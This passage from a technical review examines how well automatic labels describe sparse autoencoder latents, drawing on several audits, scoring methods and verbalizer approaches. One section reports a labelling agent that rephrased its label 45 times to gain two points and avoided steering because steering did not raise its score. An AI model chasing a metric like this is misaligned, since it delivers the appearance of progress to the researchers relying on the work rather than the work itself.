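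How much the 38% matters also depends on how someone uses the labels. Nine of the 50 labels, the seven with poor sensitivity and the two false ones, would mislead a reader about when the latent fires. The three long ones would only waste the reader's time. The authors count labels for output-centric latents as wrong, but such a label can still describe the input well. Delphi's label for latent 11, for example, had a detection score of 85.5%. That label would mainly be a problem for someone who wanted to steer with the latent.

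### Experts with lower scores than Delphi

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these failures. It also ran on Haiku 4.5, but it could look at examples from the whole activation range, read the list of promoted tokens, steer the model, and write its own test sentences. If the current label is right, some of these sentences should activate the latent and others should not. For one latent that seemed to concern video, the agent wrote sentences about music videos. They did not activate the latent, and the agent concluded that the latent responds to recorded evidence.

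The agent often did better on latents where Delphi had failed. It found that latent 20 fires on paragraph breaks and latent 6 on television nouns. But its average score was slightly lower than Delphi's. Experts in interpretability research then wrote labels too, as a check on whether the agent or the scoring was at fault. They used Neuronpedia, tested their own prompts, steered the model, and aimed to meet all five criteria. Haiku 4.5 then judged the labels from Delphi, the agent, and the experts on 27 latents.

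| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 latents |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 latents |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 latent |

The post's summary gives scores of 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. The experts' 58% is a detection score and the other two are averages of three scores, so the fair comparison is with 67.6%. The gap is still large, either because the experts wrote worse labels or because the judge could not make use of better ones.

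Latent 1 gives the clearest evidence that the judge was at fault. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert noticed that the latent also fires on "thus" in "thus far" and "to" in "to date", but a label covering all three phrases scored only 59%. A judge that applied the expert's label literally would accept every passage it accepted with Delphi's, because both labels cover "so far". It could make extra mistakes only on passages that contain "thus far" or "to date" without activating the latent, and these are rare in ordinary text. Most of the drop must therefore come from how the judge, Haiku 4.5, applied the expert's label. Perhaps it looked for "so", "thus" and "to" as separate words, which would lead it to accept nearly every passage because nearly all contain "to".

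Two other results support the same conclusion. The experts' labels did almost as well as the others on embedding, the one score that doesn't involve a judge model, so they were at least about the right subject. This is limited evidence, since embedding scores agreed least with human ratings in the comparison by Paulo and colleagues. The experts also averaged only 70% on the five latents where a single token accounts for at least half of all activation. Specialists with Neuronpedia open are unlikely to have missed patterns that simple.

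The result for latent 7 is less favourable to the experts. The human label described the latent as firing on grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and it scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. Both scores are well below chance, so the judge tended to choose the wrong passages. The paper reports that the label was accurate in manual tests, but people who test an idea on sentences they wrote themselves can easily confirm a pattern that doesn't hold in ordinary text. For latent 11, the expert described the effect on the output, and the label scored 55%. Detection only tests how well a label describes the input, so this low score isn't evidence against the expert or the judge.

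The judge probably accounts for more of the gap than the experts do. EleutherAI's earlier comparison also found human and automatic labels about equally good, which suggests that people can write high-scoring labels when they keep them simple. Rescoring the same labels with a stronger judge, or with the qualifications removed, would help settle this. Using another company's model as the judge would also help, since Haiku 4.5 wrote two of the three sets of labels it scored.

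Having such a score as its target affected how the agent worked. On latent 7, it tested four theories in five rounds, then rephrased its label 45 times to gain two percentage points, without investigating further. It seldom used steering, which could have revealed output-centric latents, because steering results did not raise the score. As its instructions improved, its labels became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label did better than both the agent and Delphi. Part of the script's advantage may be luck, because a single label's score varies so much from one draw of passages to the next.

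Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the latents themselves also limit the scores. The best label for each latent scored 91.6% on average where one token dominated, but 76.7% where no token accounted for a tenth of the activation. Some latents may have no pattern that a sentence can describe. Parkhamchuk and Payne call this evidence weak, and each of the two groups had only five latents. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, a paper from EleutherAI, argues more generally that scores based on labels make it difficult to separate how interpretable a latent is from how well its label was written and tested.

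### The other 98% of activations

The experts' labels were longer partly because the experts also looked at weaker activations. According to Parkhamchuk and Payne, these make up over 98% of the total and look much noisier than the strongest ones. If a latent fires on 20,000 tokens of a corpus, a label based on the 20 strongest examples uses only a thousandth of its activations.

These 20 examples, a thousandth of the total, are also unusually similar to one another. A latent's activation depends on how well the model's activation vector matches the latent's encoder weights. The strongest examples match very closely, so they tend to be alike. A weak activation needs only a partial match, which quite different texts can produce. An explainer model shown only the strongest examples is therefore unlikely to mention the other texts, and a reader who looks at the same examples will find the label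 convincing.

Weak activations matter less, which is one defense of such a label. A latent with an activation of 0.4 adds its direction to the rebuilt vector with a fifteenth of the weight it has at 6.0. But labels don't specify a minimum activation, and detection tests usually count any positive value, so someone who sees on Neuronpedia that a latent is weakly active on a prompt can't assume that the label fits.

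A small experiment on LessWrong, *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, suggests that the pattern can break down even near the top of the range. Its author took 40 random latents from a Gemma Scope 2 SAE with 262,000 latents, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each from its five strongest examples, and tested the labels on examples 6 to 15. The average detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance. One latent's label was about Redbubble, a site that sells printed goods. Its three strongest examples were about Redbubble, but the fourth resembled a honey shop's FAQ, the seventh was a note about a software fix, and the eighth was about Veerappan, an Indian bandit.

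Five examples are fewer than most methods use, and the author considers the split between labelling and test examples inadequate. The low scores might also come from an error in the set-up, since Delphi's labels did much better on Gemma 2. The Redbubble case doesn't depend on the scores, though. A visitor who read only the first three examples would have no reason to doubt the label.

### A score of 92.5% with under 2% precision

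Recall is the share of activating passages that fit the label, and precision is the share of fitting passages that activate the latent. Recall is low when a label is too narrow, and precision is low when it is too broad. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, noted that OpenAI's 2023 score depends disproportionately on recall. The label "the word stop" can therefore score well for the "don't stop" latent, even though it is too broad. Gao and colleagues expected this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

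Balanced accuracy counts wrong acceptances as well, but it takes no account of how rare a latent is, so even a very high score can go with low precision. Suppose again that a latent fires on 1 passage in 1,000. With its label, a judge accepts 90% of the activating passages and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest. The balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 92.5%, which looks excellent on a feature browser. In 100,000 passages, however, the numbers are:

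- 100 passages activate the latent, and the judge accepts 90 of them;
- 99,900 passages do not, and the judge accepts 4,995 of them.

Only 90 of the 5,085 accepted passages activate the latent, or 1.8%. More generally, if π is the share of passages that activate the latent, r the recall, and f the share of other passages that the judge wrongly accepts, then

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

For a rare latent, precision depends almost entirely on f. In this example, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for precision to reach one half.

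The usual tests are far too small to measure an f that low. Neuronpedia's fuzzing score uses 100 non-activating passages. Even if the judge rejected all 100 correctly, f could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, and precision could then be as low as 2.9%. Showing that f is below 0.1% for just one latent would take about 3,000 random passages without an error.

Some of the wrong acceptances are the judge's mistakes and are weak evidence about the label, but the calculation still shows what a researcher can infer from the latent. In the example, when the latent fires, the text fits the label nine times out of ten, so a researcher who sees an active latent can reasonably use the label as a first guess about why. But when a text fits the label, the latent usually doesn't fire, so the researcher can't conclude from an inactive latent that the labelled subject is absent.

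Gao and colleagues found that measuring precision took too much compute when GPT-4 had to simulate every activation, so they replaced English labels with short patterns of tokens, which a program can check quickly on large amounts of text. To build a pattern, the program takes a passage that activates the latent, finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation, and then tests which words it can replace with blanks. For one latent, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were nearly always right but missed almost half the activations. For another, precision was 0.06 and recall was 0.05. The method is well suited to latents that respond to fixed phrases, but token patterns can't express most of what an English label can.

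### Closer counterexamples and tests on new text

One can test a label on the few passages likely to cause mistakes instead of on thousands of random ones. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, select non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. For the "don't stop" latent, one such sentence might say that a bus will stop at the corner. The label "the word stop" would fail on that sentence, though it would probably pass on random ones. They report that these counterexamples expose biases in existing labelling methods.

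They also build each label from separate components, which makes it easier to describe a latent that responds to more than one thing. They then refine the label step by step with a tree-shaped search. According to the paper, both changes improve the labels. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, apply a similar idea to latents that supposedly represent reasoning. They are concerned that such a latent may respond only to words that often accompany reasoning. To test this, they insert particular tokens into text to see whether these alone activate the latent, and use a language model to look for counterexamples.

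A failed test of this kind doesn't show whether the label or the latent is at fault. The label "harmful requests" might correctly describe the examples that activate a latent, even if the latent misses half of all harmful requests. One known cause is absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of a general one. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, therefore test latents without labels. For each latent, they give GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

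The method only works if the new texts are of the same kind as the latent's activating examples. In a blind comparison, human raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% for real activating examples. So in most of the failures, the latent did not activate on a text of the right kind.

Latents with high interpretability scores but low sensitivity were also fairly uncommon. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of the latents tested had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite Tian and colleagues for the claim that most interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, but these figures don't support it. The true share may be somewhat higher than 6%, because Tian and colleagues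 filtered out rare latents and those that need a long context, which removed 79% of the latents in the dictionaries of this size.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The dictionary that Parkhamchuk and Payne audited has only about 16,000, so its latents should have relatively high sensitivity if the trend extends to smaller dictionaries. This suggests that most of the seven sensitivity failures in the audit came from faulty labels, although the audit used a different layer. Tian and colleagues also added automatic labels to the examples in GPT-4.1-mini's instructions. The texts it then generated activated the latents less often than those generated from the examples alone, apparently because some labels were too general or imprecise.

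*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses agents to test labels on new text and improve them. GPT-5 proposes four possible labels based on a latent's ten strongest examples. It writes a test sentence for each label, runs the sentence through the model and the SAE, and accepts, rejects or revises the label according to the activation. If it accepts more than one label, the final description can include several patterns.

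Han and colleagues compared the results with labels made by Neuronpedia's method, also using GPT-5. They used two measures. For generative accuracy, a language model writes sentences based only on the label, and a sentence counts as a success if it activates the latent at more than half the strength of its top example. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score on unseen passages. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

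| Layer | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Across all three models in the study, average generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59, and average predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71. Each row in the table comes from only ten latents, so the differences between layers are uncertain, but generative accuracy improved in all twelve combinations of model and layer.

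The starting values were low because most sentences written from a Neuronpedia label did not strongly activate the latent. The latents that Tian and colleagues tested, however, responded to most imitations of their examples. The two tests use different thresholds and cover different layers, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that the problem is more likely to be in the labels than in the latents.

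One case from Han and colleagues shows how a label can be too broad. Neuronpedia's method described a unit in Qwen3 4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". The unit responded to "can't", but it did not fire when the agent tested "won't" and "don't". *SAEExplainer*, a paper from June 2026, reports two similar cases. Neuronpedia's label for one latent was about web development instructions, but text written from that label did not activate the latent. The label for the other was about third-person singular verbs, but the latent fired on the word "Hates" in film titles.

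Generative accuracy can favor narrow labels. A label that names one word that always activates the latent can score well, even if the latent also responds to twenty others. Detection with random passages has the opposite bias, because few random passages show that a label is too broad. The agent also has an advantage on generative accuracy because it improves its labels by writing test sentences, which is also how the measure scores them. Its smaller gains on unseen passages are closer to what Parkhamchuk and Payne found with their own agent, which did no better than Delphi. However, *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports improvements over one-step labels for Gemma 2 models, using an agent that tests competing hypotheses on several measures.

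More precise labels are not always easier to use. One SAGE label begins "m-final subword detector (case-/domain-agnostic) with vowel+m hierarchy", which would probably have failed the audit's readability test. Testing is also expensive. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that simple labels cost less than a tenth of a cent per latent, while Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39 to $1.70. At the agent's prices, checking the twenty latents that a paper relies on would cost at most $34, but relabelling 50 million latents on Neuronpedia would cost $20 million to $85 million.

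## Two hundred Gemma Scope 2 labels, and labels read from the model itself

Parkhamchuk and Payne failed 38% of the fifty labels they judged, but those labels were newly written for their audit. *SAEVerbalizer* includes a larger audit of the labels shown on Neuronpedia. Meng, Guo and colleagues took 200 random latents from a Gemma Scope 2 SAE, read the top-activating examples of each, and compared them with the latent's Neuronpedia label. The SAE has about 262,000 latents and was trained on layer 31 of the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, halfway through the model. The intervals below account only for sampling error.

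| Finding | Latents | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coherent pattern in the top examples | 155 | 77.5% | 71–83% |
| Clear pattern, accurate label | 23 | 11.5% | 8–17% |
| Clear pattern, wrong label | 22 | 11.0% | 7–16% |

Only about one latent in nine had both a clear pattern and a label that described it.

The 22 wrong labels are labelling failures, since people could see a pattern that the explainer model had missed. For the 155 latents without a pattern, no short description of the examples could have been right. A perfect explainer model working from the same examples could therefore have raised the share of good labels only from 11.5% to 22.5%. The two failures look alike on the site because either kind of latent can have a confident label.

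The labels were right for 51% of the 45 clear latents (interval 37% to 65%). That is not far from the 62% that passed in the audit of fifty, which used stricter criteria, so most of the difference between the two audits comes from the latents without a pattern. Parkhamchuk and Payne had no such category and had a human label for all fifty of their latents. Their dictionary was much smaller, which may have made its latents more coherent. Their experts could also steer the model and test their own prompts, so they may have found patterns that are hard to see in the examples alone.

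### How far the audit reaches

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of the audited SAE's width, with a medium number of active latents per token, for most people. But layer 31 was probably a hard case, because few of its labels passed a filter that Meng and colleagues applied later in their paper. They wanted reliable labels as training data, so they had the language model Qwen3-30B filter Neuronpedia's labels for several SAEs. They used 48,000 labels for training where that many qualified, and otherwise 24,000 or 12,000. For layer 31 they could use only 12,000. Together with the 2,200 labels they had already set aside for tests, this means that between about 14,000 and 26,000 latents qualified, or 5% to 10% of the dictionary. At layer 16 of the same model, at least 50,000 qualified, or 19%.

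The filter and the audit by hand roughly agree on layer 31, which makes it less likely that the 11.5% came from an unlucky sample or an unusually harsh reader. The filter's results also suggest that the figure shouldn't be applied to other layers, because in all three sizes of Gemma 3 that Meng and colleagues studied, the layer halfway through the model had the fewest qualifying labels of the four they examined.

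The audit also depends on the authors' judgement of what counts as a coherent pattern, and they report no scoring rubric or measure of agreement between readers. They had some interest in the result, since they propose a different way of writing labels. Neuronpedia's examples for these SAEs come from conversations in many languages, so a reader could miss a pattern that spans several languages. A latent may also have a clear effect on the output even though the text that activates it looks miscellaneous, as with the output-centric latents in the earlier audit.

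The choice of text could matter too. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google first trained SAEs on Gemma's usual training text, then adapted them to the chat models with a shorter round of training on conversations. A latent left over from the first stage might respond to something that seldom comes up in conversation, so its strongest examples in a sample of chats would be weak, accidental matches. If so, some of the 155 would look coherent on other text, though nobody seems to have tested this.

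### Is the label or the latent at fault?

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to separate the two failures with several scores for the same label. Three of them concern the text on which the latent fires:

- **Clarity** tests whether the label is precise enough to produce activating text. A language model writes passages from the label, and the score compares the latent's activations on them with its activations on random passages.
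- **Responsiveness** uses existing text. A judge model rates how well each passage fits the label (not at all, partly or clearly), and the score measures whether the clear matches activate the latent more strongly than the passages that do not fit. Partial matches are left out.
- **Purity** uses the same ratings to test whether the strongest activations are reserved for text that fits the label.

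Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. If P is the chance that a random passage that fits the label activates the latent more strongly than a random other passage, the score is |2P − 1|. For example, if the fitting passage activates the latent more strongly in 75% of comparisons, the score is 0.5.

Purity is average precision, computed over the passages ranked from strongest to weakest activation. For each passage that fits the label, precision is the share of passages up to and including it that fit, and purity is the mean of these shares. If three of five passages fit and they rank first, second and fourth, purity is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92. If they rank below the two unrelated passages, purity is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/3, or 0.48. A fourth score, faithfulness, concerns steering.

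The combination of scores gives a clue to what went wrong. One unit fired on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the label was close to the right idea, but clarity was low because most sentences written about belts don't contain the expression. Another unit fired on "each" and on many unrelated words, which lowered both clarity and purity. A third unit's label correctly described its main use, but low purity showed that the unit also responded to other things.

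However, a label can have low purity even when its latent has one clear meaning. For example, a latent might fire equally on "so far" and "to date" while its label mentions only "so far". Someone therefore has to read the passages that don't fit the label and decide whether a better one could cover them.

A more direct test keeps the latents the same and changes the labels. Puri and colleagues did this with 1,000 random latents from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer the fifty labels came from. They compared Neuronpedia's labels with new ones generated from revised instructions, using GPT-4o mini as the judge.

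| Dictionary | Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 16,000 latents | New | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 65,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 65,000 latents | New | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

All three scores improved with the new labels, so the earlier low scores were not due to the latents alone. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Puri and colleagues had used the same scores to refine their instructions.

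Both sets of labels did worse on the larger dictionary. Puri and colleagues suggest that its latents stand for finer distinctions, which are harder to put into words. McDougall and colleagues, however, found that wider dictionaries had no significant effect on their automatic interpretability scores for Gemma 3 1B. The two results may be compatible, because McDougall and colleagues used a test much like detection, in which a vague label can do well. In the table, responsiveness barely falls as Neuronpedia's dictionary grows, while clarity, which requires a precise label, falls a lot. The audited dictionary is four times as wide as the larger dictionary in the table.

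### Finding the odd one out

One can also test a latent without a label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose call a latent interpretable if a person can tell activating examples from others, even if that person can't say what the activating examples share. They show someone five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent at similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other latents. They mark the active tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder, so that the marks don't give it away. Guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time.

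Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the examples came from the strongest tenth of activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for only one in seven.

These results look far better than the audit's 155 incoherent latents out of 200, but they were measured against a looser standard. People can find an intruder if the other four passages roughly resemble each other, whereas Meng and colleagues looked for a pattern definite enough to check a label against. If only latents with an accuracy above 80% counted as coherent, a third of those in SmolLM2 would pass, which is closer to the audit's 22.5%. For some latents, people can probably recognise the examples but can't describe them in a phrase. SmolLM2 and its SAEs were also much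 smaller than those in the audit. Running the intruder task on the 155 latents would show how many of them really have no pattern.

Language models can do the intruder task almost as well as people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each latent correlated with human raters' accuracy at 0.83, and it underestimated how interpretable a latent was more often than it overestimated it. Human accuracy also correlated strongly with fuzzing scores (0.77), but less so with detection scores (0.48). A feature browser could therefore screen latents with the intruder task before generating labels, and leave the label blank where the model does no better than chance.

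### Why low-numbered latents have better labels

Meng and colleagues noticed that the labels that passed their filter were concentrated among latents with low numbers. In most SAEs the number of a latent means nothing, but Google trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with a version of the Matryoshka method, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Such an SAE has to rebuild the activation vector several times, first with only a small group of latents from the start of the list, then with larger groups that contain the smaller ones. With the first m latents, the rebuilt vector is

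ĥₘ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

and training reduces the sum of the errors ‖h − ĥₘ‖² over several values of m, the largest of which includes the whole dictionary.

If the groups contain 1,000, 16,000 and 262,000 latents, latent 10 is in all three, so it has to be useful even when few others are available. This favours patterns that come up often. Latent 200,000 is only in the last group and can specialise in whatever the others miss. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* says this pushes early latents to capture general features, and reports less absorption than in ordinary SAEs. General patterns are also easier to name, which would explain the better labels.

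Firing frequency is unlikely to be the whole explanation. General latents should fire more often than specialised ones, but McDougall and colleagues found that frequently firing latents were slightly less interpretable, at least in Gemma 3 1B.

Because of this pattern, sampling the first fifty latents in Gemma Scope 2 would make the labels look better than they are. Parkhamchuk and Payne could take the first fifty from an older Gemma Scope SAE without favouring any kind of latent. The random sample of Meng and colleagues avoids this problem, but it gives a latent that fires once in a million tokens the same weight as one that fires on every page. A visitor who runs a passage through the model will mostly see latents that fire often. If these tend to have low index numbers, more than 11.5% of the labels the visitor reads could be accurate.

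### Forty latents at layer 41

The small test described earlier, in which labels for 40 latents scored close to chance, used an SAE of the same width for the same model, ten layers higher. The audit makes that result less surprising. Suppose accurate labels score 0.9 on detection and all others 0.5. If 11.5% of labels are accurate, the average is

0.115 × 0.9 + 0.885 × 0.5 ≈ 0.55

which would be hard to tell from chance with 40 latents. Even if every latent with a clear pattern had a perfect label, the average would be only 0.59. Scores near chance are therefore what one would expect if layer 41 resembles layer 31, and needn't mean that the scoring was broken.

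Embedding scores were just as poor. About 40% of the labels were, on average, more similar to passages that did not activate the latent than to passages that did.

The author objects that the labels were tested on examples 6 to 15, which are weaker than the five used to write them. This matters more for latents that fire rarely. If a latent fires on thousands of tokens, its fifteenth strongest example is still among its very strongest, and a label that fails there has a serious problem. If it fires on only a few dozen, the fifteenth may already be a weak match. Latents needed only 15 examples to be included, so the test probably covered both kinds. Splitting the fifteen at random would have avoided this problem.

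### Putting a direction into words

The alternative proposed in *SAEVerbalizer* is to write the label without looking at any text that activates the latent. A language model receives the latent's decoder direction in its own internal activity and completes a sentence that begins "The target concept is:". In outline, the method works as follows:

1. Take the latent's decoder direction d and scale it to a length of 1.
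2. Run the unfinished sentence, with a short instruction, through the model up to the layer on which the SAE was trained.
3. Add the direction to the activation vectors of the last four tokens of the prompt.
4. Let the remaining layers process the altered vectors and write a label of at most 15 tokens.

If n is the average length of the original vectors, the third step replaces each vector h with

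h′ = h + 0.2 · n · d/‖d‖

so the added part is a fifth as long as a typical vector. Without further training, Gemma 3 27B almost never gave a useful answer. Meng and colleagues therefore trained the layers above the insertion point on pairs of directions and Neuronpedia labels, using only labels that had passed their filter. To pass, a label had to score at least 4 out of 5 for precision, the latent's examples had to score at least 4 for consistency, and at least seven of eight examples had to fit the label. The largest training runs took about two hours on four graphics processors. The trained model, which they call a verbalizer, can then label a new latent from one short prompt, with no need to search a corpus.

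They tested it on latents left out of the training data by asking Qwen3-30B whether the new label agreed with Neuronpedia's. The table gives the agreement on the strict global test set, which contains 1,000 latents from across each dictionary, all with precision and consistency scores of 5. Each verbalizer in the table was trained on 12,000 labels.

| Model | About 25% of the way through | 50% | 65% | 85% |
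|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.6% (layer 7) | 17.1% (layer 13) | 8.6% (layer 17) | 4.2% (layer 22) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.2% (layer 9) | 30.4% (layer 17) | 20.6% (layer 22) | 10.0% (layer 29) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.2% (layer 16) | 39.6% (layer 31) | 37.1% (layer 40) | 20.2% (layer 53) |

Larger models did better at every depth, and late layers did worst, perhaps because fewer layers remained to turn the direction into words. With 48,000 training labels, agreement at layer 16 of the 27B model rose to 56.1%. The untrained model reached 1.2%, and training on only 1,500 labels raised this to 41.3%, so the directions contain information about the labels. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

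The same verbalizer also worked without further training on a second layer 16 dictionary with 65,000 latents, where it agreed with 65.9% of the labels in the strict test set. This is a practical advantage over methods that have to collect new examples for every dictionary.

Agreement on low-numbered latents was even higher in the original dictionary, at 80.5%, although their Neuronpedia labels had passed the same strict filter. In the 65,000-latent dictionary, agreement was lower for low-numbered latents (56.5%) than overall (65.9%), so low-numbered latents are not always easier.

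### Why agreement is not correctness

The judge's instructions count two labels as agreeing if they are synonymous, if one is broader than the other, or if they are strongly associated, so an agreement rate of 56.1% doesn't mean that 56.1% of the new labels are right. By that standard "vehicles" would agree with "the brakes of a bicycle", although the two labels would lead a reader to expect the latent to activate on very different text.

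The reference labels may also be wrong, since the filter doesn't check them against weaker activations or effects on the output. Meng and colleagues read 50 of the labels that passed and found them generally consistent with the examples, but this check also covers only the strongest activations. The verbalizer learned from such labels, so it may also have learned their mistakes, and if its label has the same mistake as the reference label, the two count as agreeing.

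This limits what the method gains from using the decoder direction. During training, the target was always a description of the text that activates the latent. The verbalizer has therefore learned to predict from the direction what an explainer model would have written about the examples, rather than to describe the latent's effect on the output.

Disagreement doesn't prove an error either. Neuronpedia labels one latent "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer labels it "forever", which is the most active token in all of the latent's top examples. For another latent, Neuronpedia has "just a basic descriptor" and the verbalizer has "mere followed by a qualifier", which again fits the examples better. Meng and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that the verbalizer can improve on a label but not how often it does.

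The test sets also leave out most of the dictionary. At layer 31, at least 90% of the latents failed the filter or had no label, so the agreement rates don't apply to them. The verbalizer will still produce a phrase for any of these latents, just as the explainer model did. It will even label directions that no text could activate. When Meng and colleagues reversed the direction of a latent labelled "lessons learned", the verbalizer produced "lesson plan". An SAE latent's activations are never negative, so there are no examples to check that label against.

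### Natural language autoencoders as labellers

Neuronpedia has tried a similar idea with a model that was never given its labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. An activation verbalizer turns an activation vector into a written description, and an activation reconstructor predicts the vector from the description alone. Both are rewarded when the predicted vector is close to the original, so the training needs no labels written by people or by an explainer model.

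Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the activation verbalizer the vector of a single SAE latent instead of a whole activation. It produced passable descriptions for some latents, and these sometimes matched the top-activating examples and the existing label. They think this method might cost less and avoid the many choices that go into an explainer model's instructions. But they call the experiment "super unscientific", don't know why it sometimes works, and warn that these models can make up explanations.

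One reason to doubt the activation verbalizer's labels is that it learned from whole activation vectors, each of which combines many latents. A single latent's direction is an unusual input, so a fluent answer may partly reflect patterns the verbalizer learned from ordinary activations.

The 40-latent test included a method meant to avoid this problem. For each of a latent's five strongest examples, a natural language autoencoder described the model's whole activation at the token where the latent was most active, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a label from the five descriptions. These labels scored close to chance, about the same as labels made directly from the examples. For the Redbubble latent, the method gave a label about e-commerce listings and selling guides, which also covers the honey shop in the fourth example but not the software fix or the bandit further down.

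Neuronpedia now also uses natural language autoencoders to score existing labels. Two of its three new scores compare the label with the activation verbalizer's description of the latent, and Lin and Chanin report that these two scores work fairly well. Like the agreement rates for *SAEVerbalizer*, they measure whether two descriptions are similar, and both could be wrong. The third score compares the latent's own vector with the one the activation reconstructor produces from the label, so it doesn't need a second description. This score is almost always very low, even for labels that look reasonable. Lin and Chanin suspect a mistake in the approach, perhaps because a single latent's vector is too unlike the whole activations that the reconstructor learned to produce.

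## One label on 101 latents

The audits and scores described so far compare a label with its own latent. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (May 2026), McCann compared labels with one another. The paper reanalysed 722 latents that researchers had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. Of these latents, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 latents across 18 layers and two models.

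These figures imply that 129 latents had a label of their own, while the other 593 shared 106 labels. McCann calls this sharing "descriptive collision". A shared label can still be correct, since all 101 latents may well respond to plural nouns.

### Labels written for a grammar task

The labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a study of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The researchers looked for circuits, which are small sets of connected latents that account for a particular behaviour. One behaviour they studied was subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They compared sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and estimated how much each latent contributed to the choice of verb.

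This method picks out latents that respond to plural nouns, so their 14% share of the collection is unsurprising. A random sample from the same dictionaries would probably contain far fewer.

A label can also be true of a latent without identifying it. Some latents in the circuits detect whether a noun is singular or plural. Others, found in Gemma, stay active until the end of the noun phrase. One of these, latent 13,561 in layer 12, fires on the tokens of a phrase whose main noun is plural, but not on a singular phrase inside it. "Plural nouns" would fairly describe the text on which it fires, but would leave out its apparent role of carrying information about the subject forward to the verb. Marks and colleagues call such latents "NP number trackers" (NP stands for noun phrase), a label that distinguishes them from the noun detectors but not from each other.

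### How much a label tells

McCann measures the problem in bits. Picking one latent out of N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits of information. If n_l latents have the label l, a reader who knows only that label still has n_l candidates and needs another log₂ n_l bits. The average information in a label is therefore

I = log₂ N − Σ (n_l / N) · log₂ n_l

where the sum runs over the different labels.

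Take eight latents, which need 3 bits. Four have the label "plural nouns", and the other four each have a label of their own. For half of the latents, the label leaves four candidates, or 2 bits. For the other half, it leaves only one candidate and no uncertainty:

I = 3 − (4/8) · 2 = 2 bits

With eight different labels, I would be 3 bits, and with one label for all eight it would be zero.

Identifying one of the 722 latents takes 9.50 bits, and the labels supply 6.65 of these on average, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits leave a reader to choose among about seven latents (2^2.85), though this is a geometric mean and doesn't describe a typical case. Each of the 129 unique labels leaves one candidate, and "plural nouns" leaves 101.

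That one label accounts for (101/722) · log₂ 101 ≈ 0.93 bits of the missing information, about a third of the total. Without its 101 latents, the remaining labels would supply 76% of the information needed and leave fewer than five candidates on average. So the choice of a grammar task makes the result look worse, but most of the collision is unrelated to plural nouns.

### Why detection scores miss it

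The labels of other latents play no part in a detection score, so a hundred more latents labelled "plural nouns" would leave it unchanged.

McCann's formal proof of this applies only when the latents sharing a label have identical activations. No description of the activating text could distinguish such latents, and neither could McCann's own remedy, which requires passages on which one latent fires and the other doesn't.

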